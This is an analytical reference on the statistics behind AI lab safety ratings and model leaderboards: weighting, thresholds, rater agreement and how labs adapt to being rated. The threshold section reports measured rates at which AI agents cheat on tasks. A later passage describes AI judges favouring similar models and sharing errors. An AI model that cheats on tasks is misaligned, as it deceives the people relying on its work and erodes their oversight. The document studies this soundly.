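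The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has a less extreme mismatch. One way to estimate effective weights is to split the spread in the overall scores between the domains:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{w_i\,\text{Cov}(x_i, S)}{\text{Var}(S)}$$

The shares add up to 100%. The last column below is approximate because it applies the formula to the published Summer 2026 letter grades.

| Domain | Indicators | Nominal weight | Weight if all 37 indicators counted equally | Share of the spread |
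|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 16.7% | 16.2% | 18.9% |
| Current harms | 9 | 16.7% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 16.7% | 10.8% | 17.5% |
| Existential safety | 4 | 16.7% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | 16.7% | 10.8% | 19.8% |
| Information sharing | 10 | 16.7% | 27.0% | 18.5% |

Existential safety separates the companies the least, because six of the nine got an F and none got higher than a D+. Governance has the same nominal weight but separates them nearly twice as much.

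The correlation ratio gives a different result. Assuming straight-line relationships, existential safety grades account for about 90% of the variation in overall scores, compared with 67% for current harms. Companies that do relatively well on existential safety also do well in almost every other domain, so the grade predicts the total even though it contributes few of the points. The first measure shows where a company's lead comes from, while the correlation ratio is better for checking whether the total tracks a particular domain.

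### Equal weights

Equal weighting still involves a value judgement about which things to weight equally. The AI Safety Index gives its domains equal weight, so an indicator tends to count for more in a domain with few indicators than in one with many. If all 37 indicators counted equally instead, the weight of existential safety would fall by about a third and that of information sharing would rise by more than half. The average of Anthropic's letter grades would rise from 2.55 to 2.68 and Google DeepMind's from 1.95 to 2.10, while Meta's would barely change. The ranking of the companies would stay the same.

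The Future of Life Institute gave existential safety a sixth of the weight to highlight companies' plans for extreme risks, which it says the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address. That is a defensible value judgement, but someone who cares more about present harms could reasonably make a different one.

Each reviewer sets the weights within a domain, and the institute acknowledges that this discretion can make grades less consistent. One reviewer might care most about a company's safety research, another about whether it has a credible plan for highly advanced AI. They could then give the company different existential safety grades even if they agreed on all the facts. The average of their grades would reflect a mix of priorities that neither reviewer chose.

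*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on financial research tasks using nine equally weighted metrics. An AI judge produces six of the metrics and a fixed calculation produces the other three, so the judge's scores carry 67% of the total weight. Giving the two groups equal weight would raise the weight of each calculated metric from 11.1% to 16.7%.

Some index makers try to remove judgement by letting a formula choose the weights. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates 158 AI benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave, and how widely results for capable models are reported on them. Its weighting method, which Zhu and colleagues call "objective", gives a component more weight if it varies more between benchmarks and correlates less with the other components. The resulting weights were close to equal, at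 32.6%, 35.7% and 31.6%.

The calculation has the advantage of being reproducible, and the rankings held up better under random noise than with equal weights. But someone still had to decide that variation and independence deserve weight. A formula like this, if applied to labs, could give very little weight to existential safety because every company does badly at it, even though their poor performance is arguably a reason to pay it more attention.

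### When new weights change the ranking

Whether a change in weights reverses two labs depends on how far apart they are and on how different their strengths are. Let $d_i$ be the first lab's lead over the second in area $i$, negative if it is behind. Its overall lead is

$$G = w_1d_1 + w_2d_2 + \dots + w_nd_n$$

Moving a share $\delta$ of the weight from area $i$ to area $j$ changes this lead by $\delta(d_j - d_i)$. Lab A leads Lab B by 25 points on testing and by 10 overall, but trails by 20 on security. Moving weight from testing to security therefore reduces its overall lead by 45 points times the share moved, and moving about 22 percentage points produces a tie. If the overall lead were only one point, moving just over two percentage points would be enough.

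If one lab scores higher than another in every domain, no weights can reverse their order. This is true of much of the AI Safety Index, where Google DeepMind has a higher grade than Meta in all six domains and OpenAI's grades are all at least as high as Google DeepMind's. Lower in the ranking, the order depends more on the weights. Alibaba Cloud does better than Meta on current harms and, based on the letter grades, would overtake Meta if that domain had more than about 39% of the weight and the other five shared the rest equally.

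Rankings on a crowded leaderboard are much more sensitive to the choice of weights. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) analysed the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models by their average on six benchmarks. None of the models is from much later than 2024, but the statistical lesson doesn't depend on their age. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.96, so a third of the weight went to measuring nearly the same thing. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the leading model dropped to fourth.

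They also tried 10,000 random sets of weights. How often the leader changed depended on how far the weights strayed from equality:

| Typical weight of each benchmark | Leader changed |
|---|---|
| 12% to 21% | 12% of the time |
| 10% to 23% | 19% |
| Every possible mix equally likely | 38% |
| One benchmark usually dominant | 63% |

The ranges in the first two rows cover one standard deviation either side of the equal weight, 16.7%. A weight of 12% or 20% would be easy to defend for any of these benchmarks, so first place depended partly on the convention of weighting them equally. The leader on equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

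Most of the ranking was more stable than the top. Without MMLU-Pro, nine of the first ten models stayed in the top ten, and about 97% of model pairs kept their order. But 1,477 models moved more than 100 places, because so many models had nearly the same score. According to Sha and Zhao, the choice of benchmarks mattered more than the weights. The best set of four benchmarks reproduced the full ranking almost as well as the five left after removing MMLU-Pro, while the worst set of four did much worse.

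The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* advises index makers to consider whether their weights should account for correlations. That helps with duplicates such as BBH and MMLU-Pro. It can't solve the opposite problem, in which two areas pull against each other. Sha and Zhao proved that if two benchmarks have correlation $\rho$, the best that any positively weighted average of the two can do is to correlate with both at

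$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

Among 188 well-known models, scores on the mathematics benchmark and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, had a correlation of −0.64. No combined ranking could then have a correlation above 0.42 with both, so any such ranking would be a poor guide to at least one of the two abilities. Among all 4,576 models, the correlation between the two benchmarks was about +0.5 and the limit about 0.87, mainly because larger models tended to be better at both.

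Rankings in FinTrace barely changed when Cao and colleagues dropped each metric in turn, rebalanced the groups and replaced the mean with the median. The top three stayed the same, and at most one pair of the 13 models swapped places. This is what we would expect from the formula for $G$. Claude Opus 4.6 matches or beats second-placed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all nine metrics, so no weights could put Sonnet ahead. The 13 models' totals are also widely spread, from 0.41 to 0.79.

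The StoreBench ranking is stable too. The top four and the last place stay the same if reliability's weight doubles to 40% and the weight of business results falls to match, or if only business results count. Doubling reliability's weight moves GPT-5.6 Sol above Gemini 3.8 Flash, because Sol is more reliable but earns less. With continuity's weight fixed at 10%, the two swap when reliability's weight passes about 31%.

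But the study's comparison with people is more fragile. Human experts averaged 0.708 and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 0.700. People were more reliable but made slightly less money, so the model would come out ahead if reliability were weighted below about 13%. The rule for choosing attempts matters even more. The team replaced three human attempts, two of them with coached retries by the same person. Counting the earliest completed attempts instead lowers the human average to 0.656, below the model's. A sensitivity test that covers only the order of the models would not detect either effect.

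The three components of the Benchmark Health Index have pairwise correlations below 0.5, so removing one loses information that the others don't supply. When Zhu and colleagues removed a component, benchmarks moved by 11 to 16 places on average, depending on the component, and by as many as 82. Removing a component is a much bigger change than modestly reweighting it, so this result mostly shows that the choice of components matters.

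### Combining rankings instead of scores

A rater could avoid exchange rates by ignoring the size of the gaps between scores. Each benchmark would then be used only to rank the models, and a voting rule would combine the rankings. In *VOTE'N'RANK*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) proposed eight such rules and applied several to older language benchmarks. On one, GLUE, the human baseline rose by up to 13 places depending on the rule. On its successor, SuperGLUE, three of the five voting rules they compared produced a different winner than the ordinary average did.

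One of the rules, the Borda count, gives a model one point for every model it beats on each benchmark. Suppose X beats Y on three benchmarks out of five, and so wins by three points to two. A third model, Z, then enters:

| Benchmarks | Order | Points for X | Points for Y | Points for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | X, Y, Z | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two | Y, Z, X | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Y now leads X, although neither model's results have changed and Z came last. Rofin and colleagues found that this happens with real data. They started with two models chosen at random from GLUE and added the others one at a time. The order of the first two changed about eight times on average under the Borda count.

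Changing the rule can't remove every problem of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can always meet four reasonable conditions. The method should produce a consistent order whatever the individual rankings are, put X above Y if every voter does, ignore other candidates when comparing X with Y, and not simply copy one voter. A rater who combines rankings therefore has to decide which condition to give up.

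Arrow's result doesn't apply to averages of scores, because averages use the size of the gaps between scores. In Rofin and colleagues' test, adding models never changed the order of two others under the ordinary average. But averaging requires the rater to set exchange rates by deciding how a point in one area compares with a point in another. A new entry can also still change the order of the others if scores depend on what else is in the comparison. The Benchmark Health Index, for example, rescales some of its measurements by the highest and lowest values in the group, so a new entry can affect all the other scores.

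A categorical rule with fixed thresholds also avoids this problem, because each lab's verdict depends only on its own results. But it doesn't rank the labs, and somebody still has to choose the thresholds.

### Why ratings of the same lab disagree

SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch puts it far behind, at 5% against 20%. The two raters looked at different evidence, but different weights could in principle have contributed as well, and Stelling and colleagues' published scores make it possible to check how much:

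| | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |

If SaferAI raised the weight of risk treatment from 25% to 33% and split the rest evenly among the other three dimensions, Google DeepMind would move ahead of Meta, so the choice of weights could explain the disagreement about the two companies' order. It can't explain the size of the disagreement, because any weighted average of Meta's four scores lies between 15% and 27%, and so can't be as low as 5%.

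*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) reached a similar conclusion about ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. It compared six rating agencies by sorting their indicators into common categories. It attributed 56% of the agencies' disagreement to differences in measurement (how they assess the same category), 38% to differences in scope (which categories they cover) and only 6% to differences in weights. The percentages may well be different for AI labs, but they suggest that arguments about weights can distract from larger problems with the evidence.

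The AI Safety Index is a partial test of measurement, because its safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence. The index's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, whereas SaferAI ranked Meta higher. They gave Anthropic a B-, which sounds much better than SaferAI's 34%. Companies revised their frameworks between the two assessments, so some of the difference may reflect real changes. The raters also had different standards in mind. SaferAI deliberately compares companies with established practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and describes its criteria as aspirational.

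Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which an agency's overall opinion of a firm influences the scores it gives that firm in particular categories. A similar effect may partly explain why grades in different domains of the AI Safety Index move together so closely, although companies with good governance may simply also do more testing. A more specific concern is that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third in its ratings with 24%. SaferAI discloses this, and good advice should improve a framework, but a framework shaped by the rater's ideas is also likely to fit the rater's criteria.

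Disagreement of this kind may not fade as raters gain experience. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, 2025), a later summary of the research, points out that ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome that could settle which rater was right. Credit ratings can be checked against whether borrowers default. Ratings of labs' safety practices are closer to ESG ratings in this respect.

Two ratings can also differ sharply without contradicting each other. IBM holds the record score on Stanford's transparency index, but it isn't among the 12 companies that METR counted as having published a safety framework, even though it signed the Seoul commitments. Under a rule that requires publication, the company with the highest transparency score would therefore fail. However, IBM isn't among the six signatories that Stelling and colleagues name as not having published frameworks despite their commitments.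 The two lists cover 18 of the 20 signatories, leaving IBM and Samsung without a stated verdict.

### Where to put a threshold

A threshold also implies a rate of exchange, though a less obvious one. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose measures include how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

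Suppose a company wants to set a maximum acceptable rate. An honest run is worth $V$ to it, and a run in which the agent cheats costs it $L$. If the agent cheats with probability $p$, using it is worthwhile on average when $(1-p)V > pL$, or

$$p < \frac{V}{V+L}$$

The threshold therefore depends on how bad the company thinks cheating is compared with how useful honest work is.

| One cheating run costs as much as | Maximum rate | Models that pass |
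|---|---|---|
| 199 honest runs are worth | 0.5% | None |
| 49 honest runs | 2% | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 19 honest runs | 5% | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 9 honest runs | 10% | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon |
| 3 honest runs | 25% | The same three |
| 1 honest run | 50% | The same three |

Any threshold between 8.0% and 50.9% gives these five models the same verdicts. People can therefore agree on which models to use even if some think a run with cheating does as much harm as one honest run does good, and others think it outweighs about eleven. Below 8%, the choice of threshold can change the verdicts. A bank that lets an agent move money might want a limit of 1%, which only Astra meets, while a company that checks all the agent's work could accept 5% or 10%.

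Random error matters more near a threshold as well. If each rate came from 1,000 independent runs, Claude Fable 5.2's true rate could plausibly lie between about 2.9% and 5.3%. That would leave some doubt about whether it meets a 5% limit, but not a 20% limit. The calculation also assumes that agents cheat as often at work as in the tests, but they may cheat more or less often.

Small errors don't matter when the threshold is in the middle of a wide gap between scores, but the gap only describes the models that happen to be on the list. Although a limit of 30% would be very stable for these five, the next model tested might score 29%, and few buyers would want an agent that cheats in three runs out of ten.

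Some sets of results have no such gap. If a regulator required a minimum total in SaferAI's ratings of 12 companies, nine would pass at a threshold of 16% and only three at 22%, so raising the threshold by six points would reverse half of the verdicts. But the same two companies would pass at any threshold between 25% and 33%. Publishing the verdicts for a range of thresholds would show how sensitive they are to the threshold, just as trying different weights shows how sensitive a ranking is to them.

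A rater can also derive thresholds from a stated rule. For each StoreBench task, Raghuvanshi and colleagues ran several simple scripted shopkeepers and usually put the pass mark halfway between the scores of the best two that traded honestly. They also required a margin on each side, so that random variation wouldn't keep changing the verdicts. The pass marks range from 0.43 to 0.76. This is less arbitrary than using 0.7 for every task, because the tasks aren't equally hard. But the choice of scripts is still a judgement about what counts as competent, and a better script would have raised the pass mark.

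Those pass marks change the comparison between people and models again. Human experts had a slightly higher average score than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but reached the pass mark on only 39% of tasks, against 49% for the model. The experts' scores varied more, and high scores on some tasks didn't help them pass others. GPT-5.6 Sol also passed more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash despite a lower average.

Conditions in a rule also have effective weights, which depend on whether dropping a condition would change who passes. If a rater required all nine of the elements in METR's comparison of safety frameworks, dropping the one on conditions for halting development would let Amazon pass. The other five failing companies each lack at least two elements, so dropping any other single requirement would change no verdict. Requiring capability thresholds therefore doesn't affect who passes under this rule, even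 though three companies lack them and they are arguably the core of a safety framework.

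## Whether different raters reach the same result

A lab rating combines many small judgements, such as whether a document counts as a disclosure or whether a threshold is specific enough. If a second rater would judge the same evidence differently, the published result depends partly on who did the rating. The simplest test is to have two people rate the same evidence independently and count how often they agree.

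### Agreement and chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same result. Stanford's transparency index reports it for every edition. In 2025, two members of its team independently scored each of 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Wan and colleagues report that the scorers disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 items, an agreement rate of 89.4%.

Even agreement that high can occur by chance. Suppose two raters ignored the evidence and each gave IBM a point on 95 indicators picked at random. They would agree on about 90.5% of the indicators, slightly more than Stanford's raters did overall.

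Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If both raters award a point on a share $q$ of the items, then

$$p_e = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Kappa can be estimated from the published figures. With the final average score of 40.69, chance agreement is 51.7% and kappa is 0.78. But the raters worked before the companies replied to their draft scores, and the replies raised the average by 9.71 points. With the earlier average of about 31, chance agreement is 57.2% and kappa is 0.75. Both estimates assume that the two raters were equally generous. The method seems to work reasonably well, since it gives 0.68 for the 2023 edition, for which Stanford CRFM published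 a kappa of 0.67.

| Edition | Items | Disagreements | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.67 (published) |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | about 0.70 (estimate) |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | 0.75 to 0.78 (estimate) |

In 2023, disagreements generally arose because one researcher had overlooked something relevant or because the two interpreted the details of an indicator differently. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), raters that year worked from reports the companies had submitted and applied the same standard for each indicator as before. Having the evidence in one place should have reduced oversights, yet agreement hardly changed. It rose in 2025, after the team had rewritten most of the indicators and made several of them more specific. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of several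 capabilities, and now has to list the ones it specifically optimised for. Clearer definitions are a plausible cause of the rise, though attributing it to any single cause would be speculative.

### Eleven disputed indicators per company

Whether a kappa of 0.75 is good enough depends on how far apart the companies' scores are. The 138 disagreements average about 11 per company. In the middle of the table, Stanford CRFM lists Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, Amazon at 39, OpenAI at 35, DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) gives Meta's score as 31. (Wan and colleagues also print Anthropic's score as 43 in one place, but only 46 fits the published average.) Neighbouring companies in this group are therefore one to five points apart.

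The same agreement rate can leave a small or large gap between the two raters' totals for a company. The totals would typically differ by about three points if the disagreements went in random directions, and would differ by 11 if one rater was stricter on every disputed indicator.

The raters then discussed each disputed item and agreed on a score, so the final totals should be more reliable than either rater's own. Even if they had settled these items by coin toss, the error in a company's total would have a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points, or 2.3 points for the gap between two companies. Errors of that size cast doubt on Google's two-point lead over Amazon. Google got a point on ten indicators where Amazon didn't, and Amazon on eight where Google didn't, so changing two judgements could produce a tie. IBM's 23-point lead over second-placed Writer is far too large for such errors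 to put in doubt.

These calculations leave out mistakes in finding the evidence. Two raters working from the same file can agree and both be wrong because a document is missing from it. For the six companies that submitted no report, the AI agent that searched alongside the Stanford team found more relevant information than the team did on an average of 13 indicators per company, and less on an average of eight. The extra information would not always change a score, but this is about as many indicators as the raters disputed.

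### When the disagreement is hidden

SaferAI shows outsiders more of its reasoning but gives no comparable measure of agreement between raters. One researcher first scored three of the four dimensions, and a second scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team repeated the process until disagreements were "minimal", as Stelling and colleagues put it. This probably makes the scores more consistent, but it doesn't measure how often a new rater would reach the same score, because reviewers who have seen a score are likely to be influenced by it.

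Dividing the work by dimension also makes comparisons across dimensions less reliable than comparisons of companies within one dimension. A strict first scorer would tend to lower all 12 companies' scores in a dimension, leaving their order mostly intact. But Anthropic's scores of 49% for governance and 21% for risk analysis and evaluation could differ partly because the two scorers applied different standards.

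Stelling and colleagues publish a quotation and an explanation for each score, so an outsider could grade a sample of the 780 combinations of company and criterion without seeing the published scores, then measure how closely the two sets agree. A weighted kappa would suit the seven-step scale because it counts scores of 25% and 50% as a smaller disagreement than scores of 0% and 100%.

Nobody outside the Future of Life Institute can check how closely the AI Safety Index's reviewers agreed, because the institute publishes averages and keeps individual grades confidential. A domain average of 3.0 could mean that every reviewer gave a B, or that half gave an A and half a C. The written comments show some differences. On governance, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers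 at these companies. Confidentiality presumably lets reviewers grade more freely, but the institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming anyone.

### How errors combine

Independent errors partly cancel in an average. If each of $n$ equally weighted scores has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in their average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Under a conjunctive rule, errors accumulate. As in the earlier example of ten gates, a lab that meets all ten conditions passes only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$) if the rater has a 5% chance of error on each.

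An error rate of 5% is realistic, since Stanford's raters disagreed in 2025 about as often as two independent raters would if each were right 94.4% of the time. Two raters with a 5% error rate would agree on 90.5% of the conditions but would reach the same verdict on this lab only 52% of the time. If they instead counted the conditions the lab met, their totals would differ by at most one 89% of the time.

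A lab that misses one of the ten conditions would pass only about 3% of the time, so the rule wrongly fails good labs much more often than it wrongly passes bad ones. That may be acceptable if a wrongful pass is far more dangerous. Rules that apply when *any* condition holds have the opposite problem. With ten conditions, a model that meets none of them would wrongly get the "high risk" label 40% of the time. With two, as in OpenAI's definition of Critical cybersecurity capability, this would happen about 10% of the time.

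All of this assumes that errors are independent, but in practice one misleading document can affect several judgements. The table uses ten conditions, a 95% chance of judging each correctly, and, for the average, an error of 10 points on each score.

| How errors are shared | Typical error in the average | Chance that a lab meeting all ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Each judgement has its own error | 3.2 points | 60% |
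| Five pairs, with the same error within each pair | 4.5 points | 77% |
| All ten share the same error | 10 points | 95% |

Shared errors make the average less accurate, and they make the conjunctive rule less likely to fail a good lab. They also limit how much a bigger panel can help. For example, all the institute's reviewers work from the same grading sheets, so if a company's statement in those sheets is false, adding reviewers won't remove the error.

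### The experience of examiners

Examiners also choose between averaging marks and requiring candidates to pass every exam paper. Researchers in educational testing have generally found that the second kind of rule, called conjunctive, fails more candidates and gives less consistent decisions, because the result can depend on the least reliable paper.

Labs A and B can stand in for the candidates. Suppose that the scores in the first table of this reference are their true levels, and that each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Lab B truly has at least 50 in every area, but the chance that all three of its measured scores reach 50 is

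$$0.93 \times 0.69 \times 0.84 \approx 0.54$$

The main obstacle is security, where its true level of 55 is close to the minimum. By contrast, its measured average reaches 50 about 96% of the time. Lab A's average is higher than Lab B's 89% of the time, so in this case the composite fairly reliably ranks the lab with weak security first.

Exam boards often let candidates retake a paper they failed. Jason Millman pointed out the drawback in *If at First You Don't Succeed* (1989), which is that extra attempts also help unqualified candidates pass. The labs show both effects:

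| | Passes at the first attempt | Passes if it can repeat each failed area once |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A (should fail) | 7% | 13% |
| Lab B (should pass) | 54% | 88% |

More precise measurement improves both results. If the error in each area were 5 points instead of 10, Lab B would pass on the first attempt 82% of the time, and Lab A almost never would.

### Letter grades near a cutoff

When an average is converted into a letter grade, a small difference in the score can change the grade, much as it can with a pass mark. In the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Anthropic narrowly missed a B- and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. Readers can use the Winter 2025 edition to check how stable the scores are and how the institute rounds them.

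| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 letter if rounded to the nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | D |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | D- |
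| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 (F) | F |

All 17 letter grades in the two results tables are consistent with rounding down, and the institute calls the grade values "grade boundaries", which also suggests rounding down. Rounding to the nearest grade would have raised the grades of six of the nine companies in the Summer edition. Anthropic would have received a B-, and eWeek's headline that no major lab topped a C+ would have been false.

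The Summer edition gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in the text introducing the results, both for a score of 2.28. A different rounding rule wouldn't explain this, because the sentence in the text also gives Anthropic a C+ for 2.66. OpenAI's C+ may be left over from the previous edition.

OpenAI's letter grade fell after its score dropped by 0.03, while Google DeepMind's stayed the same after a drop of 0.07. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a grade by one step, usually 0.3, the overall score would rise by about 0.01. Two such changes, which a single reviewer could have made, would probably have been enough to give OpenAI a C+. The panel changed by more than that, since two of the eight reviewers left and one joined. So the drop from C+ to C is almost no evidence about whether OpenAI became less safe. Its domain grades are more informative. They rose for current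 harms and existential safety and fell for risk assessment, governance and information sharing.

Comparing the editions also roughly shows which parts of the ranking are stable. The scores of the eight companies in both editions have a correlation of 0.96, but this comes mostly from the large gap between the top three and the rest. Among the other five, which were within 0.19 points of each other in Winter 2025, the correlation is only 0.14. Some of that reshuffling reflects real changes, such as Meta's fuller safety framework, so the low correlation isn't due only to unreliable scoring. Still, a reader in December 2025 would have been unwise to read much into xAI's lead over Meta.

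### Close scores on model tests

Model tests have less room for disagreement about evidence, but chance affects them too. A model may answer differently when the tester runs it again, and the authors of the test could have chosen other questions. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The CritPt subset has 40 physics problems and HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions. For a model that scores 50%, the 95% margin is about 15 percentage points on the CritPt subset and 3 on HLE-Diamond. Each test makes up 10% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, so these margins equal about 1.5 and 0.3 index points. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point when version 5 of the index launched. Running each CritPt problem several times reduces the random variation in a model's answers, but it can't make up for having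 only 40 problems.

The formula can overstate or understate uncertainty. Two models that take the same test face the same hard questions, so the difference between their scores is usually more certain than their separate margins of error suggest. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller therefore recommended comparing models question by question. Miller also warned that questions often come in related groups, such as several about one passage. Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, and the correct standard error can be more than three times the simple one.

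Choosing different questions can reverse the order of nearly tied models even when the overall ranking hardly changes. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) tested this on five older benchmarks, using open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. It used exam designers' method for finding questions that favour one group of candidates over another of equal ability, with model families as the groups.

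They split the models' developers into two halves. Using the models from one half, they selected the 50% of each benchmark's questions with the smallest family differences, while preserving the benchmark's mix of topics and difficulty. They then ranked the other half's models on those questions, and repeated the process with the halves swapped. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen questions.

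Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families changed order. Pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other were much less stable:

| Benchmark | Close pairs reversed, questions with small family differences | Close pairs reversed, random questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
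| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

When one model led another by less than a point on MMLU-Pro, it also ranked higher on the new selection of questions barely more than half the time. Some reversals come from using a shorter test, but in the first four benchmarks, the questions that treated model families more equally caused many more reversals than random selections did. No family benefited consistently across benchmarks, so a reader can't correct for the effect with a fixed adjustment, such as taking a point off every Qwen model.

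The exact rates may not carry over to current models or to an index that combines nine tests. A difference between model families also doesn't make a question unfair, since one family may really be better at some kinds of problem. But someone choosing between two models less than a point apart would do better to consider price, speed or results on their own tasks.

### Language models as graders

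Raters increasingly use language models to grade work that has no single correct answer. One model can apply the same instructions to thousands of submissions, which removes the differences between human graders. However, any bias the model has affects the whole ranking.

The usual test is whether the model agrees with people, but people often disagree with each other. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had professionals compare pieces of work on tasks from 44 occupations. Their automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Chance would give roughly 50%. By this measure the grader was almost as good as another expert, but neither was very reliable on a single comparison. The best models of late 2026 may well be better graders, but this is hard to show by comparing them with experts who disagree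 this often.

AI graders tend to make the same mistakes, so using several of them improves accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's data, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. If three graders are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 97% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 90% when they always err together. High agreement between two AI graders is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

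Shared mistakes can also favour particular models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Changing the grader can also affect some models more than others, as it did when Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points on the Artificial Analysis index.

Zheng and Yang used two language models to label the content of test questions. They hid the benchmark and the model families from both models, analysed the two sets of labels separately, and counted a pattern as confirmed only if it appeared in both sets and held in at least three benchmarks. This protects against the quirks of one grader, but a rater still needs people to grade a sample of the same work to catch mistakes that both models make.

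## How companies and models adapt to being rated

A company that wants a better rating can improve what the rating is meant to measure, improve only what the rater measures, or get the measure changed. A score can rise through a mixture of these, and the form of the rating affects which is easiest.

Suppose Lab A has 45 weeks of staff time, and each additional point takes one week in disclosure, two in testing and three in security.

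| | Testing | Security | Disclosure | Average | At least 50 in every area? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A now | 90 | 35 | 85 | 70 | No |
| After 45 weeks spent on the average | 100 | 38 | 100 | 79 | No |
| After 45 weeks spent on the rule | 90 | 50 | 85 | 75 | Yes |

To raise its average, a lab first goes after the points that take the least time, which leaves only ten weeks for security. Under the rule, the lab puts all its effort into security, but only until that score reaches 50, and it gets no credit for partial progress. If Lab A had 30 weeks instead of 45, it could raise its security score to 45 and would still fail, so it might prefer to spend the time arguing for a lower minimum, or simply lower the minimum if it writes its own rule.

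### New disclosures

The best evidence that ratings can improve labs' behaviour comes from Stanford's transparency index. In 2024 its team asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, each company released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and the mean score rose from 37 to 58 on the same 100 indicators. About half of the points for AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer came from this new information.

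Some points were easy to earn. In the 2025 edition, nine of the 13 companies named the provider of their computing power. Six of these were established technology firms, which only had to say that they used their own machines. Without that indicator, the established firms earned 18.8% of the points for computing and the start-ups 21.4%. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model, a disclosure that could have cast doubt on its benchmark results.

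Other disclosures were more useful. An earlier study found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models' weights had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues report that the index prompted some of these disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A published description lets outsiders ask better questions, but it doesn't make the weights harder to steal.

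IBM raised its score from 64 to 95 between 2024 and 2025. Its answers had real content, although almost all of them copied the format of the example disclosures that Stanford had supplied, which looks like teaching to the test. For example, IBM broke down the roughly $10 million cost of one of its models, when only one other company gave any figure. IBM may also have had less to lose from disclosure, since it sells mainly to businesses that want to know where a model's data came from.

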